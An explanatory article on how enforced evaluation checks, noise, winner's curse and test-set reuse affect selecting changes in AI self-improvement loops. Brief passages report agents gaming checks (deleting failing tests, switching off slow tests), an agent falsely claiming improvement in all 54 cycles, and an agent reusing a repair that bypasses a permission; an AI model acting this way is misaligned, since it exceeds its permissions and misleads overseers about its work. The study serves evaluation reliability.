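# Enforced evaluation checks for selecting changes to an AI system: when they make selection more reliable, and how overlap, drift and gaming undo the gain

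## How changes to an AI system are proposed, tested and selected

An AI system built around a large language model also includes written instructions, tools, stored notes from earlier work and the program code that connects these parts. Developers can change any of these without retraining the model, and many now do so in a loop. A person or another model proposes a change, the developers run the changed system on a set of tasks, and they keep the change if the system does better than before. The next round starts from the version they kept. Changes to a training procedure or to the model's weights can go through the same loop.

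An enforced evaluation check is a test that every later change in such a loop must pass. One example is a rule that no change may break a function that worked before. Adding a check can make the choice among proposed changes more reliable, though it does not by itself improve the proposals. The choice becomes more reliable only if the check catches faults that the existing tests miss and does not block too many good changes.

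### One round of the loop

The example below uses a coding agent, a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a software project. Before each task, the agent reads a file of instructions about the project. Most of the set-up follows *Skill Issue* (Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev, 2026), which studied loops that rewrite such a file. The four rewrites per round come from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), which used classification and mathematics tasks. The example's scores are fictional.

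The file now in use is called the incumbent. A proposer, here a language model, reads the incumbent, a description of the tasks and four examples of failure, then writes four new versions. Each new version is called a candidate, and so is the agent with that version loaded.

The agent then attempts the same 40 tasks with the incumbent and with each candidate. These tasks are called the selection set because their scores determine which file is kept. To make each task, Kozyrev and colleagues reversed a change that the project's developers had already merged and asked the agent to supply the missing code. The grader is the group of tests that began to fail when the change was reversed, and the agent solves the task if they all pass again. The agent works in a copy of the project without its version history, since it could otherwise look up the original change and paste it back. Kozyrev and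 colleagues paid an average of $0.84 per attempt, so trying four candidates on 40 tasks would cost about $134 at that rate.

Suppose the agent solves 21 tasks with the incumbent file and 19, 22, 24 and 25 with the four rewrites. Each task also includes a sample of tests that passed before the agent started work, and the loop's check rejects a rewrite if the agent breaks any of these tests while using it. The agent breaks some on two tasks with the fourth rewrite, so the third becomes the incumbent despite its lower score. If no rewrite had both passed the check and scored above 21, the old file would have stayed.

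The gate consists of all the enforced checks and the rule that turns their results into acceptance or rejection. Acceptance criteria differ a good deal between gates. *Veritas* (2026) describes a loop that ran for 32 rounds on four benchmarks to improve a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks. Its developers accepted an edit if the mean change over the benchmarks was positive, no benchmark became worse, and the edit passed the loop's regression checks. Only the first condition requires improvement, because failing either of the others rules out an edit but passing them doesn't count in its favour.

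### What carries over into the next round

The accepted file carries over to the next round, and the other three are normally discarded. The evaluation environment also carries over. It consists of the tasks, graders, checks, acceptance rule, and permissions that determine what the agent and the proposer may read or edit. Some loops also record failures. SkillOpt, one of the two optimisers that Kozyrev and colleagues tested, temporarily stores rejected edits so that the proposer does not offer them again.

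Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, divide each round of self-improvement into three operations: generating candidate changes, selecting one, and committing it to a persistent state that includes memory, skills, tools and model parameters. Treating commitment as its own step shows why a bad choice lasts. In one of their examples, a coding agent finds a repair that bypasses a permission, and the repair becomes one of its reusable skills. The agent can then keep using it long after the original task has ended.

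Adding a better check does not undo the selection of a candidate that has already been accepted. Suppose that, a week after the round above, the developers notice that the new instructions lead the agent to switch off slow tests, and they write a check for this. The check may persuade them to go back to an older version, but the faulty instructions stay in place until they decide to do so, and the damage from that week remains. The check can improve selection only in later rounds where a candidate with the same fault would otherwise be accepted. If the loop stops before then, or no such candidate appears, the effort of writing it is wasted.

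Developers can measure what a check adds to the others with two rates. Its added catch rate is the share of harmful candidates that it stops, counting only those that pass every other check. Its added rejection rate is the share of helpful candidates that it wrongly stops, again counting only those that pass every other check. A check that catches many harmful candidates can still have an added catch rate of zero if the other checks would have caught all of them.

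A check can help only if later candidates face it. An enforced check is one that every candidate must pass and the proposer cannot skip or change. An advisory check produces a warning or recommendation, which someone may disregard. Permissions determine which kind a check is, however sternly it is worded. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), the tasks for the final scoring sit outside the agent's workspace, so a barrier protects them. The ban on editing certain fixed sections of the agent's instructions is itself an instruction, so it relies on the agent to comply.

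A mandatory gate can also fail to filter out bad changes if the agent judges its own work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Park and Choi in which the gate relied on the agent's own judgement. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles and the gate accepted all 54, although 56 percent of the measured changes were zero or negative.

### Better proposals and better selection

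A loop can get better because the proposer writes better candidates, or because the gate chooses better among candidates of the same quality. Hu and Tang's model of a single round keeps the two apart. Let the true effects of K candidates follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and let each measured score contain an independent error with standard deviation e. On fresh tasks, the expected true effect of the candidate with the highest score is then

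$$\mu + \kappa_K \, \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

where κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates. The proposer determines μ and s. The evaluation determines e.

A hypothetical example shows how much e can matter. Suppose the average rewrite is 2 percentage points worse than the incumbent (μ = −2) and s is 3. If the scores had no error, the top-scoring rewrite of four would be about 1.1 points better than the incumbent on average. With an error of 9 points, the top scorer among the same proposals would be about 1 point worse on average. This is also why a gate needs the option of rejecting all of them.

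Better selection can improve results only to the extent that the candidates differ in quality. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) gives the arithmetic for choosing between two responses. Suppose exactly one response is adequate in 20 percent of pairs. A selector that picks the adequate response in 75 percent of those pairs, compared with 50 percent for random choice, raises the overall share of adequate choices by 5 percentage points. If the two responses in every pair are equally good or equally bad, no selector can improve the result. The same applies to choosing between two versions of an instruction file.

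Whether proposal or selection limits an improvement loop is an empirical question. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Resolution Hypothesis* that selection is the limit for systems with frozen weights, because useful candidates exist but noisy evaluations fail to identify them. They define an evaluation's resolution as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. The paper recommends measuring the proposer and the selector separately. To measure a proposer, one draws more and more candidates and tests them carefully and repeatedly to find out how good the best one really is. To measure a selector, one fixes the pool of candidates and finds out how good its choice is.

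Holding the pool of candidates fixed matters because a check can affect both which candidates are proposed and which one is selected. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) uses a verifier's feedback on candidate solutions to write new ones: a repaired version of the winner, a repaired version of the runner-up, and an attempt by a different approach. A development loop that shows the proposer why its last candidate failed may similarly improve later candidates. A rise in final scores would then not show whether the check had become better at choosing among them.

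### How selection goes wrong

False acceptance means accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, and false rejection means turning down one that is better. Published rates of false acceptance use different definitions. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) counts an accepted change as false if its re-measured effect is zero or negative, and as harmful only if it is negative. Zeng and colleagues count an acceptance as false only if the candidate is actually worse.

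Sampling noise is the most obvious cause of both errors. The 40 tasks are a small sample of the agent's future work, and the agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In the example, the third rewrite led the incumbent by 24 to 21. Suppose the agent solved eight tasks only with the rewrite and five only with the incumbent. If the two files were equally good, the rewrite would still lead by three or more on those 13 tasks about 29 percent of the time. Picking the best of several rewrites makes such a chance lead more likely.

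Overfitting through reuse builds up over many rounds. Each new incumbent has won on the same 40 tasks, partly because it suits those tasks or was lucky on them, so the incumbent's score there can rise while performance elsewhere does not improve. ZayxShawn compares the loop to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever reaches significance. Detecting the problem requires a held-out set of tasks that play no part in proposing or selecting candidates. Hu and Tang define inflation as the score on the selection set minus the score on held-out tasks. A lucky incumbent may also block real improvements, since later candidates have to beat a score raised by luck.

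Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This is partly because a score is true quality plus error, so choosing the highest score also favours a large error. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this form regressional. Gaming, by contrast, occurs when a candidate passes a check without delivering what the check was meant to secure, for instance because the agent deletes the test it was failing. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a loop that keeps whatever passes will keep such candidates too. Drift is a change in the tasks, the candidates or the graders after which a check's verdict no longer means what it did.

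### Where the practice comes from

The enforced check comes from regression testing in software. Programmers rerun old tests after each change to check that nothing has stopped working, and when they fix a bug they often add a test that reproduces it, so that they will notice if it returns. The held-out set comes from machine learning, where researchers tune a model on one part of their data and measure it on another. A held-out set becomes less reliable as it is reused. Cawley and Talbot wrote about overfitting in model selection in 2010, and in 2015 Dwork and colleagues, and Blum and Hardt, studied what happens when researchers repeatedly use the same held-out data.

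Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, set a stricter standard for accepting changes. It rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with benchmark scores. Its coding agent edited its own code for 80 rounds, and the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repair tasks from real software projects, rose from 20 to 50 percent. To join the archive of versions, a new agent just had to compile and still be able to edit code. Its score affected only how often it was chosen as a parent for new versions. The agent could not modify the rules for the archive or for choosing parents.

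Later systems changed more of the loop. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the pooled success of an agent and all its descendants, because an agent's own score poorly predicts how its descendants will perform. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) lets the agent rewrite the mechanism that generates proposals but keeps the evaluation fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) makes the evaluators replaceable as well. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only at set checkpoints, and only if it scores higher on a fixed set of human or objective labels. The system then erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never compares candidates judged by different standards.

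The ICLR 2026 conference lists *Darwin Gödel Machine* as a poster. This is unusual in this field, where most studies are 2026 preprints posted before any peer review.

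## Measuring what the existing tests can tell apart

Before developers write a new check, they can find out how small an improvement their existing tests can detect, without adding tasks or graders. They run the incumbent several times on the same tasks, see how much its score varies between runs, and compare that variation with the gains recorded in the loop.

### Running an unchanged system again

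An agent's score varies between runs because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, and one different choice can lead the agent to a different solution. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this variation by running each of six coding-agent configurations ten times on 500 repair tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which reviews such measurements, reports that these runs diverged within the first few percent of tokens.

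*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that code generation is not deterministic even when developers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its choices, to zero. Hu and Tang saw the same with short mathematics problems. Their models always took the most probable token, but a server processes requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the output. With one unchanged instruction, the results on up to 9.8 percent of the problems differed from one run to the next, and accuracy ranged from 61.0 to 64.3 percent. A deterministic grader always gives the same code the same verdict, but it doesn't remove this variation because the agent may write different code on each run.

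The fictional coding agent from the example above solved 21 of 40 tasks with the incumbent file. Suppose its developers run it nine more times and the ten scores are 21, 18, 23, 20, 22, 19, 21, 24, 20 and 22. The mean is 21 and the standard deviation is 1.8 tasks, or 4.6 percentage points. At $0.84 per attempt, the nine extra runs cost about $302. A comparison involves two noisy scores, so the difference between single runs of two equally good files would have a standard deviation of √2 × 1.8, or about 2.6 tasks, which is only slightly less than the three-task lead of the rewrite that became the new incumbent.

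*AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one unchanged configuration, with a mean quality score of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. About 60 percent of the variance came from whether the agent's final state passed formal verification, and most of the rest came from the two parts of the score that cover pitfalls and the end result. Of 32 test points, the agent passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and had mixed results on the other 16. Developers with a test set like this can use most of their repeat runs on the unstable test points, but they still have to run the stable ones, because a new candidate may fail some that the incumbent always passed.

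Five runs give only a rough estimate of noise. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 0.94 from five runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 2.7. With ten runs, the range narrows to roughly 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value.

### How many runs a claimed gain needs

Zeng and colleagues separate two kinds of variation. Evaluation noise, σ, is the standard deviation of the score when the same candidate goes through the same evaluation again. Run-to-run variance, τ², is the variance in the final version's true quality when the whole loop is repeated from the start, because the proposer writes different rewrites and the gate keeps different ones. The score from one run of the loop, evaluated once, has variance σ² + τ².

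To estimate the two parts, one repeats the loop R times and evaluates each final version M times. The variance among the M scores of one version, averaged over all versions, estimates σ². The variance among the R mean scores estimates τ² after one subtracts σ²/M, the noise that remains in each mean. For comparing two methods, the number of independent runs that each needs is

$$N \ge 2\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta}}{\Delta}\right)^2(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$$

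where Δ is the true difference one wants to detect. The two z values come from the standard normal distribution. They depend on α, the risk of announcing a difference that does not exist, and on the power 1 − β, the chance of detecting a difference that does. With the usual 5 percent risk and 80 percent power, the formula reduces to 15.7 (τ² + σ²)/Δ².

Someone comparing one particular candidate with the incumbent can leave out τ², because both versions already exist. In the example, σ is 1.8 tasks, so detecting a true lead of three tasks takes six runs of each file, and a lead of one task takes 53. Solving for Δ instead gives the resolution, the smallest true lead that the developers would detect 80 percent of the time. With a single run of each file, it is about seven tasks out of 40. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* similarly recommends, for its 500 tasks, about nine runs per agent to detect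 a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. For the least noisy configuration, eight runs were enough for the 1-point gain.

Published gains are often too small for the evaluations behind them to detect reliably. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on loops that improve agents with frozen weights. The proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results came with an estimate of variance, and only six averaged over more than one run of the loop. Zeng and colleagues then measured σ and τ for seven such methods on four benchmarks, with at least eight independent runs of each loop. Detecting a 3.4-point difference would take about five runs per method on SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. With one run per method on Terminal-Bench, the best of four methods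 would score highest only 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Much of this uncertainty comes from evaluation noise, which is easier to reduce than run-to-run variance because nobody has to repeat the loop. Evaluating each final version many times would reduce the runs needed per method on Terminal-Bench from 23 to about three.

A loop can use its own noise measurement when deciding which changes to accept. *RRSI* (2026) describes one that sets a noise tolerance between 0.004 and 0.020 in score, depending on the setting, with two or four trials per task. A coding candidate whose lead falls within the tolerance is accepted only if it also costs less to run or changes a kind of component that no earlier winning edit had changed.

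Reruns measure the noise between attempts, but not the error from using a small sample of tasks. To cover both sources of error, Hu and Tang compare two versions task by task. Let q be the share of tasks that exactly one version solves and Δ the difference in success rates. Each task contributes a variance of v = q − Δ², and the standard error over n tasks is √(v/n). In the example, the agent solved eight tasks only with the rewrite and five only with the incumbent, so q is 13/40 and the standard error is about 8.9 points. If both files are as noisy as the ten reruns suggest, noise between runs accounts for about 6.5 of those points. Because variances add, an error of about 6 points would remain however often the developers repeated the same 40 tasks, and they could reduce it only by adding tasks.

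### Choosing between candidates by their scores

Noisy scores do the most harm when better candidates exist and the loop fails to keep them. To find out whether better candidates exist, Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills (files of advice for a coding agent) from logs of the agent's work on ten Terminal-Bench tasks. One of the best skills from a similar pool contains advice to use exactly the class and function names a task specifies, because the hidden tests check for those names.

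The agent tried ten other tasks 16 times with each of the 100 skills. It succeeded 49.2 percent of the time with a randomly chosen skill, and an estimated 61.8 percent of the time with the best skill for each task. Most of that rise is luck, because Zeng and colleagues got 58.4 percent when they applied the same calculation to 100 simulated skills that were equally good. Only the remaining 3.4 points are evidence of real differences between skills. That gap shrinks to 2.2 points, with overlapping uncertainty bands, when the statistical model starts with more assumed variation among skills.

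The paper also points to one skill with which the agent solved 57.5 percent of its attempts across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the pool's average. Chance alone could put the highest of 100 equally good skills that far above the average, because each skill's average comes from 160 attempts and has a standard error of up to 4 points.

Zeng and colleagues tested selection methods on a second pool of 100 skills, using 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. A method chose between skills based on one attempt with each, and the choice was judged by the agent's other attempts, at least seven per skill and task. Choosing by whether the attempt passed picked the better of two skills 49.7 percent of the time, give or take 1.9 points. The selection rules of two existing optimisers, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, used two attempts and did so 48.6 percent of the time. Language models that read the full log of an attempt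 did no better, at 45.4 to 49.0 percent depending on how they had to judge it.

These selectors based each choice on a single task, so each score was just one pass or one fail. When success rates are similar, about half or more of such comparisons end in a tie. Zeng and colleagues broke ties at random, which pulls the result towards 50 percent. A development loop usually adds up results from many tasks, so its choices should be better.

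Their re-evaluation of complete loops is closer to ordinary practice. SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA each ran eight times with each of two models, and scored candidates by one attempt on each of 18 Terminal-Bench tasks. By those scores, the agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. Zeng and colleagues then reran every version the loops had produced on the same 18 tasks, with eight attempts per task. The results now ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. The loops had kept versions that happened to score well on their single attempts. Overfitting to the tasks cannot explain the drop, since the tasks were the same both times.

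The repeated loops all started from the same version, but by the final round the true quality of their incumbents had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points across loops, as one would expect if each round of noisy selection were a step in a random direction.

In a further test, Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite 16 times, averaging 16 attempts at each validation task instead of the usual one. The mean final test score rose from 61.4 to 64.4 percent. The score of the best version from any run rose from 64.8 to 72.7 percent, but the mean is the safer guide because the best score is the highest of 16. With single attempts, an ordinary candidate would sometimes score as high as 80 percent by luck and become an incumbent that no later candidate could beat, so the loop stalled within four rounds. Averaging prevented most of these lucky scores, but each validation required 16 times as many attempts.

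Developers can detect more differences between candidates, with fewer resources, by measuring what the agent does before it answers. Zeng and colleagues measured the share of an agent's own test commands whose error messages it could read. The variance from evaluation noise was 13 to 57 times smaller for this measure than for the final pass-or-fail result. In another case, a method reduced the share of file edits that the agent followed with a test by 18 percentage points, but the success rate did not reveal this clear change in behaviour. An agent that tests its work more often may not solve more tasks, so developers still have to find out whether a detected change is good.

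Selection can also fail when answers are graded exactly, if the model choosing among them can't see the grades. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models sample eight answers to each of 86 competition mathematics problems and then pick one. GPT-5.4-mini had a correct answer among the eight on 54.7 percent of the problems but picked a correct one on only 41.9 percent. Letting a stronger model from another family choose raised the result by 3.5 percentage points, and letting a weaker one choose lowered it by 2.3. These models chose among answers rather than versions of a system, but a loop that lets a model judge its own candidates depends on the same ability.

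### The winner's curse

The highest of several noisy scores usually overstates its candidate's true effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Hu and Tang calculate its size for one round of a loop. Let s again be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and e that of the errors that differ from one candidate to the next. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of σ_w = √(s² + e²). The share of their variance that reflects real differences is h² = s²/σ_w². For the best-scoring of K candidates, the expected overstatement is

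$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma_w\,\kappa_K$$

The top scorer appears to beat the average candidate by σ_w κ_K, but only the fraction h² of that advantage is real. Animal breeders use the same relation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

Suppose the candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the loop picks the best of four, and each item in the selection set has an error variance of 0.05. With 100 items, the variance of a candidate's error is 0.05/100 = 0.0005, so the standard error is 2.2 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2.2²), or 3 points, and h² is 4/9. The selected candidate scores 1.03 × 3 = 3.1 points above the average candidate, but its true effect is 1.4 points above average. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of selection set.

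| Items in the selection set | Apparent lead over the average candidate | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,600 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The smallest test set produces the largest apparent lead and the worst choice. Adding candidates does not fix this, because it increases both the true lead and the overstatement. With 16 candidates and 100 items, the pick would look 5.3 points better than the average candidate but would actually be 2.4 points better.

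These leads are over the average candidate, which may be worse than the incumbent. If the average candidate is 2 points worse, the candidate picked using 100 items looks 1.1 points better than the incumbent but is really 0.6 points worse. With 400 items, it looks 0.4 points better but is 0.2 points worse. The candidates also share any error in the incumbent's score. If the incumbent scored low on these items by chance, every candidate looks better against it than it really is. This shared error averages zero on fresh items.

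The formula applies to the top scorer before the gate decides whether to accept it. The overstatement is larger among accepted candidates, because the gate has rejected those with unlucky scores. In Hu and Tang's example, a single candidate that is truly one standard error worse than the incumbent has about a 16 percent chance of scoring better. When it does, its score overstates its true effect by 1.53 standard errors on average.

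Hu and Tang tested the model on Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, classifying bank customers' messages or solving school mathematics problems. They scored every rewrite on 600 items, picked the best of each round using some of those items, and measured its lead again on the rest. When they used 16 items to pick the best rewrite, its lead on the rest was between 1 and 51 percent of its lead on those 16. Across nine settings, the model predicted this percentage with an average error of 6 percentage points.

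In loops that used small selection sets from the start, the prediction was accurate on average for changes accepted in the first round. With 16 items in the selection set, the gains from these changes were overstated by 9.1 points, close to the predicted 9.0. The prediction was less accurate for individual settings. On bank messages, the overstatement was 12.9 points rather than the predicted 7.0, though the measured figure comes from only four accepted changes.

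### Reusing the same items in every round

After the first round the model no longer applies, because the incumbent has already won on the items used to judge its successors. Hu and Tang therefore measured inflation directly, fixing their design and hypotheses before the first run. Each loop ran for 20 rounds with four rewrites per round, and they repeated each setting eight times. With a reused set of 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. The larger set reduced inflation by about 15 points in three of the four settings and by 10.5 points in the fourth, where the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance.

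A larger selection set made the loops' reports more accurate in every setting, but improved the final instructions only in some. On question classification, the smaller of the two Qwen models gained 13.7 points of held-out accuracy with 16 items and 24.2 with 256. On school mathematics, the gain did not exceed 3.1 points at any set size.

One reason is that few rewrites after the first round helped. The loops began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question", which is easy to improve, and 75 to 100 percent of first-round rewrites improved it on question classification. In later rounds, depending on the setting, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the incumbent, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger proposers changed these figures little. In loops that started from a competent instruction and used a newer model with 16 items,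 the reported gains on the two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

An evaluation needs finer resolution to be useful when good candidates are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 rewrites are 3 points better than the incumbent and 90 are 3 points worse, and the loop accepts any rewrite that scores higher. With a standard error of 3.2 points, it would accept about 8 of the good rewrites and 15 of the bad ones, so roughly two out of three accepted changes would make the system worse. Using four times as many items would halve the standard error, and the loop would then accept nearly all the good rewrites and two or three of the bad ones.

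This also bears on Zeng and colleagues' claim that selection, not proposal, holds these loops back. Their pool contained useful skills, and regressions made up only about 30 percent of the pool on which they tested selectors. In Hu and Tang's loops, most later proposals were harmful, and a perfect selector would often have had nothing worth accepting. Whether selection or proposal limits a given loop depends on how much room the incumbent leaves for improvement.

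Inflation also occurs outside home-made loops. GEPA returns the candidate with the best score on a validation set that it reuses throughout a run. Hu and Tang found that, with 16 validation items, the gain measured by this score was 38.8 points on question classification, compared with 19.2 on held-out data. On bank messages, it was 18.8 points, compared with 1.2. With 256 items, the validation and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points. These figures concern the scores GEPA uses for selection, not its developers' published results, which came from separate test sets.

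A small audit set can correct a loop's reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the first instruction and the current one on 64 items not used in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 items uses on its candidates. The audit removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is about as large as a typical gain in those loops, and detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

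### How far the results reach

The two studies cover different parts of the field. Zeng and colleagues worked with agents whose weights stay frozen, and they tested individual candidates only on Terminal-Bench, where long tasks make scores especially noisy. Changes made by training the weights may behave differently. Scores may also be less noisy for more capable models, but in the study noise fell mainly where success rates were already close to 100 percent, which left little to improve. On Terminal-Bench, the median evaluation noise was 3.5 to 4.0 points for all three models tested. Larger improvements are easier to detect, though many of the largest gains the researchers audited vanished once they repaired faults in the grading.

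Hu and Tang changed only written instructions and used small models, with at most 27 billion parameters. Their tasks had fixed correct answers and involved no agents. An agent's attempts vary, which would add noise. If that noise differs between candidates, Hu and Tang's model predicts a larger winner's curse for the same spread of true effects. They also found that stricter acceptance rules did not improve whole runs.

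Loops in which a language model writes candidate programs may avoid much of this problem if the programs themselves run without a language model. If the program and its test are deterministic, a second run gives the same score, so evaluation noise is zero. Running the program usually takes little compute, so the loop can run many test cases, and a crash or a slow function shows the language model which part of the code to examine. Zeng and colleagues mention steady gains from such loops in code for graphics processors, abstract puzzles and Atari games, but leave open whether resolution limits these loops too.

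Determinism removes only the noise between runs. A program that sorts 50 test files quickly may be slow on other files, and a loop that reuses those 50 will favour programs that suit them. Hu and Tang found scores inflated by 13 to 20 points even though their graders were deterministic and each instruction kept one fixed set of results throughout a run. Determinism prevents this inflation completely only when the test covers everything the program has to do, as when the goal is to find the shortest route through one particular set of cities.

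## Turning a known failure into a check, and testing the check

More attempts and more tasks make a score more precise, but a fault the score doesn't measure needs a new check. Developers reproduce the failure, state the requirement it broke, and write a check that fails on the faulty version and passes on a repaired one. They then test the check with planted defects and harmless changes, and later compare its results with what happened in use.

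### Choosing what to check

An agent can solve as many tasks as before while using far more tokens. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source agent harness (the software that gives a language model its instructions, tools and context). They ran each release with the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-vetted set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones, while the share of tasks solved showed no significant trend.

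Version 0.1.5 used 52 percent more tokens per task than the version before it and still solved 26 percent of tasks. Version 0.3.0 used 131 percent more than its predecessor and solved 33 percent of tasks, up from 26. The paper's discussion section lists these increases as 139 and 182 percent, but its token counts give 52 and 131 percent. Both releases passed all the project's automated checks. The project had more than 300 tests, but none ran the agent on a coding benchmark or limited its token use.

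A limit on tokens per task might have blocked both releases, though the second may have been worth the extra tokens. Tokens per solved task would be a fairer measure. This rose from 0.8 to 1.3 million with version 0.1.5 and from 1.0 to 1.8 million with version 0.3.0. The second release's gain of 7 points is uncertain. Two attempts at the same task ended differently 12.3 percent of the time, which implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for the difference between two releases. One or two of the 34 steps between releases would show a change of 7 points by chance alone.

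A failure is worth turning into a check if the existing tests missed it, a later candidate could repeat it, and the developers would reject a candidate because of it. To apply the last condition to token use, the developers have to decide in advance how many extra tokens they would accept to solve one more task.

### Reproducing the failure

In the fictional example, the developers notice after a week that the new instruction file led the agent to switch off slow tests. To reproduce this, they pick tasks from parts of the project with slow tests, then run the agent 20 times with the new file and 20 with the old one. Suppose the agent switches off a slow test in six runs with the new file and in none with the old. If the file made no difference, all six would be runs with the new file only about 1 percent of the time, so the file is the likely cause.

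The developers also learn how often the failure occurs, which they need to know to design the check. At a rate of 30 percent, a check that inspects one attempt would miss a faulty file 70 percent of the time, and one that inspects nine attempts would miss it 4 percent of the time. The loop already runs every candidate on 40 tasks, so the check can use those attempts instead of running new ones if enough of the tasks involve slow tests.

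Saving the code changes, or patches, from the six faulty attempts also helps. If the check reads finished patches, the developers can test it on the saved ones without running new attempts.

### Stating the requirement

The developers could use a word search to ban instruction files that tell the agent to skip tests, but a later file could cause the same behaviour in other words. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, reports the same problem in a harness for testing AI agents that help banks validate credit models. Some of the harness's checks search the case files for wording that gives away the answer, but three paraphrased hints, such as a change log that mentions a "superseded parameter table", still pass all 64 checks.

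A better requirement describes the result. Every test that ran before the agent's work must still run afterwards, unless the task calls for removing it. The check can then compare the lists of tests that ran before and after, regardless of what the instruction file contains.

Models that write their own checks often test a step in the process but not the result. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had agents write programs that then ran without a model, for example to play the arcade game Seaquest or to compile a daily report in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications. The researchers told the agents to write down what each rule relied on and to check it at every step, then changed the environment. They counted a program as failing when it kept less than half of its original score, and counted the failure as missed when the program's checks flagged nothing in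 most runs.

In programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the checks missed 52 percent of failures in Seaquest, 55 percent in a second arcade game, 64 percent in managing a simulated web service and 89 percent in AppWorld. In the fifth domain, a survival game, they caught all eight failures. One Seaquest program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one when the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made divers swim away from the submarine, it never reached any, so the check was never triggered, even though rescues fell to zero. A simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number missed only 7 to 9 percent of failures in the first three domains. AppWorld had no such rule because programs there get no information about whether their reports are correct.

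The agents were able to write better checks. Cao and colleagues added one paragraph to the instructions, explaining that only a broken check would call the agent back. With new programs, Codex's misses fell from 69 to 6 percent in Seaquest and from 95 to 0 percent in AppWorld. All 16 new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, and without these checks they would have missed 70 percent. In AppWorld, Codex compared the applications' answers to independent requests.

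The same paragraph did little for three open models, which still missed 84 to 100 percent of failures in AppWorld. Codex's exact miss rates are uncertain because a few kinds of change caused most of the Seaquest failures. The 95 percent intervals for its Seaquest miss rate are 37 to 93 percent without the paragraph and 0 to 21 percent with it. The study tested checks that run while a program is in use, so telling a model what an acceptance check is for may help more or less than this, but trying it takes only one added paragraph.

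The improvement loop gave the agents no reason to write good checks, because it kept a new version only if the program performed its task better. Developers who ask a proposer to write both candidates and checks should therefore score the checks separately.

### A check that fails on the fault and passes on the repair

The new check should reject all six saved faulty patches and accept the patches the agent wrote with the old file. The developers need both results, because a check that rejects everything would also reject the six faulty patches.

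Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, measured how often a model can write a test that meets both conditions. Their test agent read a bug report and the faulty code, then wrote a test. The test had to fail cleanly on the faulty code, meaning that it ran properly and failed because the code gave the wrong result, not because, for example, a file was missing. In a separate audit, hidden from the agent, the test also had to pass on the reference repair. The agent, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, met both conditions 22.2 percent of the time before training for this task and 62.2 percent after.

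Bad tests were worse than no tests. A second agent, which repaired the bugs, solved 61.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified without tests. When it could see a test's output after each attempt, it solved 57.3 percent with tests from the untrained agent and 65.3 percent with tests from a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol. These tests only had to fail on the faulty code, since no repaired version exists when someone first reports a bug. Developers who turn an old failure into a check have often repaired it already, so they can also require the test to pass on the repaired code.

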